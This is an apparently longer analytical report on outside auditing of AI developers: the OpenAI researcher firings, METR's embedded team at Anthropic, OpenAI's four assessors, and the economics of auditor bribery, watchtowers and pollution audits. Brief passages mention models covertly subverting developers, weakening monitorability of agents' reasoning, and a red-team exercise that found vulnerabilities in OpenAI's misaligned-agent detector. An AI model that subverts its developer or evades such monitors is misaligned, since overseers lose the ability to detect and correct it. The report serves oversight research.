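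Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI linked their dismissals to their dealings with outside evaluators. In his statement in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He adds that "talking to METR was my job", and believes the true reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

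OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it had found a breach of trust beyond anything in their open letter, and that it does not dismiss people for raising safety concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

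The two accounts can overlap. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, relates that people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal the three had allegedly shared confidential information with a third-party safety organisation. The dispute is therefore partly about whether that sharing was part of their jobs or went outside OpenAI's procedures. Nobody outside the company can settle this without knowing what they shared and what the rules allowed. Both the researchers and OpenAI have an interest in their own version.

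The effect on audits doesn't depend much on who is right. An outside auditor learns a great deal from employees who point to the right log or mention that a test went badly. If employees can't tell which conversations would get them fired, the cautious ones will say less. In a statement, Wang warned those still at OpenAI that working closely with outside safety groups could get them dismissed without explanation.

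The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. It also urged the company to keep its promise on embedded auditors and preserve the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors. Clear written rules would help more than a statement of agreement, because employees could check a planned conversation against them.

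### METR's team inside Anthropic

Earlier in the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been bargaining for significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

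Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

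The six evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture (the design of the model). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. The six also work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers with other Anthropic projects can't see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the six from showing a puzzling result to other METR colleagues.

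METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only within narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what the passage contained. So if Anthropic abused the categories to hide an embarrassing result, readers could still learn that METR disputed the redaction.

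Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. First-tier evaluators do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

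The approval rule makes a favourable first-tier report less informative. If a company publishes every clean review and half of the critical ones, the published reviews will make it look better than it deserves, even though each is honest. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents, though he still preferred the arrangement to none. His objection is a serious one because access to every file helps little if auditors have time to read only some of them, as Wijk and colleagues found at OpenAI. But a shortage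 of auditors is easier to fix than a veto, since Anthropic could admit more people without changing the terms.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that regulators send examiners whether or not the bank likes them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about the reviewers' independence.

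METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. The first, on 20 October, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings. The second, on 5 November, covers risks from automated research and development, meaning AI that does the work of improving AI. Anthropic says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Redaction is especially awkward when the subject is automated research, because readers would want those commercially sensitive details to judge how quickly AI is speeding up Anthropic's work.

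METR's earlier work on the same subject shows how a reviewer can manage the problem. METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report in May. It published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for expected changes to Anthropic's text, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how the verdict changed once the company responded. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public evidence behind the review, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark where such evidence informed its conclusions.

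### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four "assessors": Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a separate task. Apollo's task is the most similar to METR's at Anthropic, and its team is the same size. Apollo published the main terms of its agreement.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; CNA's account gives no end date | Six people for four months |
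| What the auditor can see | Internal tools and information, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four set questions |
| What it can't see | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Staff | May share information as with a colleague | OpenAI selects whom Apollo may speak to |
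| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo will examine four questions about subversion, meaning covert work by a model against its developer's intentions: whether training rewarded it, whether demanding tests elicit it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports, which it says will list the questions it could not assess.

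OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion as well as incidental secrets. A reader could then learn that Apollo found a safeguard inadequate without learning why. The terms thezvi quotes let OpenAI "request" redactions, and Apollo does not say whether it can refuse. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction reduces the damage, because it can warn readers when a conclusion rests on evidence they cannot check.

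Apollo also can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes the finding independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, Apollo can look for the gap in the records and publish what it finds. If the records are missing or Apollo can't access them, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

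There is a fair case for such a rule, since engineers misremember things and a company shouldn't have to answer for gossip in a published audit. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control where the least is written down, which is where conversations are most useful. It may also expose the person who spoke. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can meet, so a request to attest to a particular fact could make its source easy to guess, and those staff will remember what happened to Korbak and Balesni.

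METR's task at OpenAI is much narrower than its task at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and study saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The two have provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

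Transluce will assess the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after the main stage of training. The engagement lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, since a developer's most capable system may be one that only its staff use. Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models while they train. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. This work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit that outsiders can rely on.

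### The dispute over employee-level access

Critics said at once that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. *Thezvi* points out that the engagements are short, that assessors have no access to Slack, where staff hold many of their internal discussions, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine discloses.)

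All three dismissed researchers regard the November terms as a retreat. Balesni says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access. If his memory is accurate, OpenAI was offering less access than Altman had promised within about three weeks of the pledge.

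The missing check on OpenAI's practices seems more serious than the missing Slack account. An assessor with complete training records could still not learn that managers had ignored an earlier warning or released a model before a test was finished. The November assessments mostly examine models and their safeguards, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the company as a whole. By that standard, METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, because METR can report on practices and incidents as well as models. But permission to examine a company's practices doesn't guarantee a thorough examination, and six people may not be enough for one.

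OpenAI addresses some of this in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company calls the agreements a first phase, with further embedded engagements to follow in the longer term, and argues that different investigations need different kinds of access. It says the assessors helped shape its protocols, which have to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no settled norms for such work. It also links the agreements to the Accord. Thezvi finds that link plausible but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and so did not explain why the access differs from what he promised.

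OpenAI has also allowed outsiders to publish unwelcome findings since the dismissals. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI admits outsiders only for show, though testing one system is much less intrusive than examining how the company makes decisions.

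Despite its criticism, Thezvi welcomes the four assessments as a first step and considers the partners credible. OpenAI and Transluce plan to begin a second engagement early in 2027. It would last about eight weeks and include access to more models and to information on how test results affect decisions to release them. If it goes ahead, an outside assessor would get a first, partial look at what OpenAI does when a test goes badly, which the November terms leave out.

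## When a bribe pays, and how fees, bonds and penalties change that

An auditor with full access to a developer's records can still leave a failed safety test out of its report if the developer makes that worth its while. Such a deal is possible when the developer saves more by hiding the result than the auditor expects to lose by helping. Let *S* be the developer's saving, *L* the auditor's loss if the deal comes to light (in fines, lost clients or a lost licence), and *q* the chance that it does. Both sides can gain from a bribe when

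S > q × L

Suppose reporting a failed test would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million. If the auditor takes a bribe to hide the failure, it has a 30 per cent chance of being exposed and losing $20 million, an expected loss of $6 million. Any bribe between $6 million and $50 million therefore leaves both of them better off, while everyone else gets a false report. With a bribe of $28 million, each would expect to be $22 million ahead.

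A government that wants to deter this deal through the auditor's penalty alone has to raise the loss to about $167 million, so that a 30 per cent chance of exposure gives an expected loss of $50 million. If the chance of exposure were 90 per cent, a loss of about $56 million would be enough. In the formula, a higher penalty can always make up for a lower chance of exposure, but an auditor who has only $10 million can't lose $167 million.

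These figures assume that the developer keeps its saving even after exposure. If exposure causes the delay after all, a 30 per cent chance of exposure reduces the most the developer would pay for silence from $50 million to $35 million, and the penalty needed falls to about $117 million. At a 90 per cent chance of exposure, the developer would pay at most $5 million, so the penalty needed falls to less than $6 million.

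The government could also fine the developer for paying the bribe. In this simple version, the deal stops being worthwhile once the two penalties together exceed about $117 million, however the government divides them. Being able to choose the split helps when the auditor is a small nonprofit and the developer is one of the richest companies in the world.

### Hidden payments

Much of the economic theory of such deals starts from the work of the economist Jean Tirole. His *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) analysed organisations with three levels: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who knows more than the principal about how well the agent has done it. One of his examples is an auditor who examines a firm for the company taking it over.

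His main illustration is a factory where a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer checks a sample and reports to the employer. If the employer can see every payment, it can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer the same wage whatever the report says, so that the engineer has no reason to lie. It then pays the worker according to the report. But if the worker can pay the engineer in secret, both gain when the engineer reports few faults and they share the worker's extra pay, and the employer would do better not to hire an engineer at all.

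Tirole called this an extreme example, because the employer sees only that the parts arrived and can never discover the lie. An employer that later learns something about quality, perhaps from customers' complaints, can tie the engineer's pay to what it learns, which makes the reports somewhat useful. In the formula above, the complaints raise *q* above zero.

Tirole expected that most hidden payments would not be money. Neither side can sue over an unpaid bribe, so each has to trust the other. He argued that long relationships make this trust easier, and saw this as a reason why organisations bring in consulting firms and governments rotate civil servants. The same reasoning counts against leaving one team of evaluators inside an AI developer for years, though a team that leaves after a few weeks may never learn where to look.

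A developer can also bribe the auditor earlier, before the auditor has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes bribing a supervisor to misreport findings from bribing a supervisor not to monitor. The second kind is probably harder to expose in an AI audit, because a test that was never run leaves no failed result for someone to find later, and the auditor can blame a lack of time.

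Harsher fines for unsafe models can make bribery worse. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, modelled shareholders who rely on an auditor's report about a manager, and found that a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer. Suppose a regulator adds a $100 million fine for every failed test that an auditor reports. Hiding a failure would then save the developer $150 million. Even if the developer still faces both the delay and the fine when exposed, it would pay the auditor up to $105 million to hide the failure, and the penalty needed to deter the auditor rises from about $117 million to $350 million. A fine for bribery lowers the bribe the developer would offer, because the developer pays that fine only if it bribes.

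In Kofman and Lawarree's model, auditors are useful only if the manager has a lot to lose, so low fines don't solve the problem either. They concluded that shareholders should deter misconduct less than they could, even if punishments are unlimited and auditing is free, because preventing collusion costs too much.

Their model also includes external auditors, who cost money but, by assumption, never collude. The best arrangement may be to send them in at random.

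### High pay, bonds and rewards

Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed two of the classic remedies for bribery in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*. One is to monitor enforcers and pay them well enough that they do better by staying honest. The other is to give them a share in victims' claims for compensation, so that they profit from enforcing the law.

High pay works by giving the enforcer something to lose. Becker and Stigler considered a job that lasts two periods. In an invented example, an auditor is offered a $1 million bribe in each of two years, and its employer has a 25 per cent chance of finding out and dismissing it before payday. In the second year, the auditor must earn at least $4 million more than it could elsewhere for the risk of losing that extra pay to offset the bribe. In the first year it needs no extra pay, because dismissal would already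 cost it the second year's extra $4 million. An auditor is therefore most tempted near the end of its contract, which is an argument for a large final payment or pension that it forfeits if it cheats.

High pay is an implausible deterrent at the scale of the earlier example. The auditor's extra earnings would have to be worth about $117 million to outweigh a $35 million bribe with a 30 per cent chance of exposure. The pay must also depend on honesty. If the developer pays the fee and can end the contract, a higher fee gives the auditor more to lose by reporting unfavourably.

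Becker and Stigler also considered making enforcers post a bond. The auditor deposits a sum, gets it back if it does the audit honestly, and forfeits it if someone proves that it cheated. This costs the relying party much less than extra pay, but the auditor has to find the money. A bond of $117 million would exclude most research groups and leave the work to firms with rich owners or rich backers in the industry.

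The other difficulty is that an honest auditor can lose its bond through an innocent error or a panel's misjudgment. Even a 2 per cent chance of losing a $117 million bond this way means an expected loss of about $2.3 million per audit. The auditor would have to charge for that or avoid the hardest cases. Whoever keeps forfeited bonds also profits from making accusations.

Rewards for reported violations need no deposit. Suppose again that the developer would pay at most $35 million and the auditor's expected loss from taking the bribe is $6 million. The auditor can gain up to $29 million by taking the bribe, so a larger reward for reporting the failed test would make reporting more profitable. But if the reward comes from a fine on the developer, each extra dollar of fine adds 70 cents to the largest bribe the developer would pay, so the fine has to reach about $97 million before the auditor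 earns more by reporting.

A reward that large also invites extortion. An auditor that could earn $97 million by reporting a failed test can threaten to file a false report against a developer whose model passed. The report would cost the developer $147 million in delay and fines, so any payment between the two sums would leave both better off than if the auditor filed it. If developers have to pay whether or not their models are safe, they have less reason to make them safe. Bova et al. warn that auditors who earn money by catching companies could find it easy to fake or exaggerate unsafe behaviour. Paying only for findings that somebody else can reproduce would reduce this risk, but it would require another round of testing.

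Rewards also go to auditors who would have reported the failure anyway. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) studies a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so must reward both for refusing bribes. If nine auditors in ten are honest, nine-tenths of the reward money changes nobody's behaviour. It can be cheaper to let the dishonest ones take their bribes and accept weaker deterrence. That may be reasonable in an expenses department, but it is much harder to accept where one hidden failure could injure many people.

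### Watchtowers for payment channels

Designers of cryptocurrency systems have tried to build the bond and the penalty into software. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and Bitcoin's can record only about seven transactions a second. Two people who trade often can avoid this limit by opening a *payment channel*. They deposit money on the ledger, exchange signed statements of how it is currently split between them, and publish only the last statement.

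*Hashcashed Reputation with Application in Designing Watchtowers* (Rahimpour and Khabbazian, 2020) gives an example of how one partner might cheat. Alice and Bob each deposit two bitcoins, and their first statement gives them two each. Bob then buys something from Alice for one bitcoin, so the second statement gives Alice three and Bob one. But Bob still has the first statement, signed by both, and could publish it to get his bitcoin back.

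To protect Alice, Bob has to give her a "justice transaction" when they sign the second statement. If he later publishes the first statement, the ledger holds the money for a fixed period before paying out, and Alice can take all four bitcoins by publishing the justice transaction in that time. If she is offline for the whole period, the first statement takes effect.

Alice can therefore hire a watchtower, a program that someone else runs to watch the ledger for her. She gives it an encrypted copy of the justice transaction and the first half of the old statement's identification number. When a transaction whose number starts with that half appears on the ledger, the watchtower uses the second half to decrypt the justice transaction and publishes it. Until Bob cheats, the watchtower's operator can't tell whose channel it is guarding.

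Bob can bribe the watchtower to do nothing. He gets one bitcoin if he closes the channel honestly, two if the old statement stands, and none if the watchtower acts, so before he cheats he would pay up to one bitcoin for its silence. A watchtower that has already collected a small fee from Alice loses nothing by missing the deadline. But if it has also deposited more than one bitcoin, which goes to Alice if it fails to act, it would lose more than Bob would be willing to pay. Exposure is almost certain, because the ledger shows both the old statement and the absence of a reply.

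A watchtower needs a separate deposit for each promise it makes. In PISA, an earlier design, the watchtower puts up a deposit and gives its customer evidence that anyone can check if the watchtower fails. Liu, Szalachowski and Sun (2020) point out in *Fail-safe Watchtowers and Short-lived Assertions for Payment Channels* that the watchtower can use the same deposit to secure all of its customers. A watchtower with three bitcoins on deposit and ten customers like Alice could collect nearly ten bitcoins in bribes on the same day and lose only three.

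Partly because Bitcoin's simple scripting language can't run more complex contracts, Rahimpour and Khabbazian proposed giving watchtowers reputations that are expensive to replace. A watchtower performs a long computation tied to its own identity, and each further point of reputation takes about twice as much work as the one before. If it breaks a signed contract, the customer can publish proof, and the watchtower has to start again under a new name. The electricity it has already paid for therefore serves as its bond. To account for simultaneous bribes, they assume that a watchtower never has more than a set number of offers open, and advise customers to hire only watchtowers whose reputation cost more than that number times the value of the contract. A larger group of cheats acting together would defeat the scheme.

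### The arithmetic of Brick

*BRICK* (Avarikioti, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single watchtower with a committee of "Wardens", with 13 as the recommended number. The Wardens never see how Alice and Bob divide their money. Each signs a receipt for the number of every new statement, and Alice and Bob treat a statement as final once nine have signed. If one partner stops responding, the other can close the channel with closing messages from nine Wardens, and the money is divided according to the highest-numbered statement that any of those nine reports.

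Up to four Wardens may not have heard about the latest statement, so Bob needs at least five to lie before he can close on an old one. If a Warden signs a receipt for statement 8 and then a closing message for statement 7, the two signatures contradict each other. Anyone can check them, and a program on the ledger transfers that Warden's deposit to the partner who submits them.

Each Warden deposits a quarter of the channel's value, which is one bitcoin if the channel holds four. A Warden will want more than one bitcoin to lie, so bribing five Wardens would cost Bob more than five bitcoins, which is more than the channel holds.

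Some Wardens might misbehave without a bribe, out of malice or because someone has hacked them. If four of them help Bob this way, he has to bribe only one more, and could gain nearly three bitcoins after paying the bribe. But he would gain more by reporting the four, because their contradictory signatures entitle him to four bitcoins in deposits and he still receives his own share of the channel. Avarikioti and colleagues use this comparison to show that even a selfish partner gains most by closing the channel honestly.

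The protection is expensive because 13 Wardens have to lock up 13 bitcoins to guard four. The proof holds only if no more than four of the 13 would misbehave regardless of money, and at least the richer partner acts in its own interest. Two malicious partners could walk away and leave the Wardens' deposits locked indefinitely. Liu and colleagues argue that watchtowers of any kind may not be worth paying for when people use many channels for small sums.

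They also changed what happens when a watchtower goes silent. In earlier designs, an old statement goes through if the watchtower stays silent, so Bob can bribe it to do nothing or knock it offline. In their design, the watchtower regularly publishes a confirmation of each channel's latest state, and a partner who tries to close without one has to wait longer. Their security analysis mostly assumes that the watchtower is honest, so this alone doesn't stop bribery. But if Bob wants his money quickly, he has to bribe the watchtower to put a false statement on the public record. A rule for AI releases could similarly hold back a model until the auditor signs a statement about each required test, instead of releasing it unless the auditor objects.

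### Paying a guard that catches nobody

Brick's Wardens receive a small fee for every update they sign, whether or not anyone cheats. Several earlier designs paid watchtowers only when they caught someone cheating. In one of them, *Towards Secure and Efficient Payment Channels* (Avarikioti, Laufenberg and colleagues, 2018), both partners set money aside when they open the channel. If one partner cheats, the watchtowers that passed along the published proof of fraud share that partner's reserve. The paper includes a proof that watchtowers earn most by following the rules, but its calculation of their pay assumes that a fraud has happened.

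*BRICK*, which shares two authors with that paper, points out that a partner who knows a watchtower is looking won't cheat, so the watchtower never earns anything and nobody has a reason to run one. Suppose that watching costs 1 a month and a catch pays 100. The watchtower breaks even if it catches one fraud every 100 months. If its presence cuts fraud to one case in 200 months, it recovers only half its costs and closes down, and the fraud can start again. Rahimpour and Khabbazian add that a watchtower paid this way may have reason to encourage fraud.

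Bova et al.'s warning about bounties for AI auditors comes from the same problem. In their model, a careful auditor spends 1 more than a careless one and catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies, while the careless one catches none. The government can't tell the two apart. It can offer 1.2 per company audited, either as a bounty for catching an unsafe company or as a vigilance payment, which the auditor keeps unless it misses unsafe behaviour.

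Companies are racing to build a new AI capability. In Bova et al.'s most detailed example, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If an auditor catches it, it has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company. A company can always do the safety work, never do it, or do it only when facing a careful auditor. Over time, auditors and companies tend to copy peers who are doing better.

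Putting these numbers into the model's formulas gives the auditor's net income in each situation:

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilance payment, careful auditor | Vigilance payment, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |

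Under the bounty, a careful auditor never earns more than a careless one. Under a vigilance payment, a careful auditor earns more only when companies adjust their behaviour to how careful the auditor is. In the simulation, when companies had reason to take risks that society would rather they avoided, no auditors were careful in the long run under bounties. Many, though not all, became careful under vigilance payments. Once every company is safe, a careless auditor earns 1 more than a careful one, so auditors become careless and unsafe behaviour can return.

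The table's comparison is also rather unfavourable to bounties. At a 60 per cent detection rate, a bounty of 1.2 doesn't cover the cost of care even if every company is unsafe. A bounty above about 1.67 would, but Bova et al. argue that spending more on bounties wouldn't reduce risk. Their reasoning holds here, because a careful auditor still earns nothing from companies that behave well while it is watching.

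A more important assumption is that the government takes back the payment every time an auditor misses an unsafe company. If it discovers only some of the misses, a careless auditor keeps its payment for the rest. When companies are safe only in front of careful auditors, being careful then pays only if the payment times the chance of discovery exceeds 1. With a payment of 1.2, the government has to discover more than 83 per cent of misses. If it discovers 30 per cent, the payment has to be above 3.3. Secretly testing some of the auditor's work might raise the discovery rate, but to find 83 per cent of misses the government would have to do a good deal of auditing itself.

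The model also counts it as a loss when auditing stops companies that society would prefer to let run. Raising the payment makes more auditors careful, but it also slows down low-risk companies. A government regulator with the same detection rate would deter all the unsafe behaviour that society wants to prevent, but would slow down many more low-risk companies. Bova et al. think private auditors strike the better balance when nobody knows the risks, because auditors give up where they can't change what companies do.

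That verdict depends heavily on who suffers from a disaster. In the basic version, only the company that causes it does. For large language models, Bova et al. use an example they call purely illustrative, with a 50 per cent risk of disaster and a fourfold speed advantage from skipping safety work. The example mostly favours leaving companies alone, but they acknowledge that confining the harm to one company is unrealistic. If harm to everyone else amounts to 20 per cent of the benefit of getting the technology as soon as possible, auditing does significantly better.

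Bounties can still be useful when the company offers them. Bova et al. note that software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws, and that these programmes work well at modest cost. The company wants to hear about the flaw and is usually not penalised for it. If a regulator began to punish companies for what bounty hunters found, the arrangement would resemble the failing bounties in Bova et al.'s model. They extend the warning to reputation, because an auditor that gets its next contract by catching someone in the last one is also working for a bounty.

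The model doesn't cover bribery, because its auditors choose only how hard to look. A careful auditor that deliberately overlooked an unsafe company would lose a payment of 1.2, while the prize in the companies' race is worth 100 per unit of time. If the two amounts are on comparable scales, a company could outbid the government with a tiny fraction of its winnings. A vigilance payment of that size can get an auditor to buy better tests, but it would not keep the auditor from lying about the results.

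### What ordinary audits lack

Brick can punish a bribed Warden because the offence consists of two contradictory signed messages, so nobody has to ask what the Warden knew or intended. An AI auditor that leaves out a failed test has signed nothing false, and it can say that the test was badly designed or that the failure seemed minor. Some honest auditors would correctly give the same reasons. A forfeiture rule strict enough to catch the dishonest auditors would also take money from honest ones, who would then charge more or decline the work.

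Forfeiture is also automatic on the blockchain. A program already holds the deposit and pays it out as soon as it receives the proof. An auditor's penalty usually has to go through an investigation, a professional body or a court, and may come years later or not at all. Each step lowers *q* in the collusion formula and gives someone else a chance to take a bribe.

The deposit is also harder to size for an audit. Bob can't steal more than the channel contains, so the Wardens know in advance how much they need to put up. Nobody knows how much a developer would gain by hiding a dangerous result, and a bond that is ample if the result would cause a two-week delay may be far too small if it would end a product line.

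Auditors could borrow part of the method by signing precise statements, such as the date of a test, the version of the model and the score, and giving a regulator a sealed copy of the raw results before discussing them with the developer. If the published score later differed from the sealed one, the contradiction would be almost as plain as a Warden's two signatures. This would not help if the auditor agreed not to run a test or described a severe result in mild words.

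Brick also lets the person who might be cheated help choose who keeps watch. Alice and Bob agree on the Wardens before they open the channel, and both pay them. People who rely on an AI audit rarely get to help choose the auditor.

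## Auditors chosen and paid by those they audit

A developer that chooses its own auditor may never need to bribe it, because it can give next year's contract to a firm that asks fewer questions. Nobody has to propose a deal or hide a payment, so an investigator who went through both sides' accounts would find only an ordinary audit fee. The chance of exposure in the collusion formula is therefore close to zero.

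Suppose a garage makes a profit of $50,000 a year from one dealership and expects to keep its business for another five years. If a harsh report adds 30 percentage points to the chance that the dealership leaves at once, the garage loses an expected $75,000 by writing it. The dealership gets this influence at no extra cost, since it would have paid for inspections anyway.

Inspections can become more lenient on average even if every garage reports honestly. Some mechanics are sincerely less exacting than others, and sellers of bad cars will tend to go to them. Their garages grow while stricter ones lose customers, so the lenient garages do a larger share of the inspections.

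Shopping around also works among equally strict garages, as long as sellers can discard reports they dislike. In the earlier example, a garage found 80 per cent of serious faults and reported them all, yet a car with a clean report still had about a 5 per cent chance of being faulty. If sellers can try up to three such garages and show only a clean report, and the garages miss faults independently, 49 per cent of faulty cars get a clean report, and the chance that a car sold with one is faulty rises to 11 per cent. If sellers had to get three inspections and publish them all, fewer than 1 per cent of faulty cars would get three clean reports.

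### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on what happens when someone other than the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. The researchers ran it with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state in India. It covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the state's two largest cities.

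Since 1996, plants like these had been required to hire a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of waste water and boiler fumes, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. So the system already had licensing and rotation, which reformers often propose as remedies.

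Audit prices were suspiciously low. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants under the usual system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors can charge less if they invent readings instead of taking them.

The researchers left 240 plants under this system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a reformed one. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning, as an independent check called a *back-check*. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received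 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning their auditors. For airborne particles from boilers, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, with 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found that 59 per cent were over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who measured the fumes and then lowered the readings for dirty plants would have had no reason to raise them for clean ones, so some had probably not measured at all and had written down a number within the limit.

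Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of back-check readings were within the limits, compared with about 85 per cent of the auditors' readings for the same plants. Auditors therefore falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. This differs slightly from the share of plants they misreported, because each plant had about seven readings. The reformed system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

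Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned it than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the reformed system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

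The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Truthful reports reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator was likely to act on them. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent for plants above ten times the limit.

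Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The bonuses for accuracy may have had an effect of their own, since reported pollution at plants in the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump at other plants. But the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately, so this estimate depends on assumptions about how reports would have changed without them.

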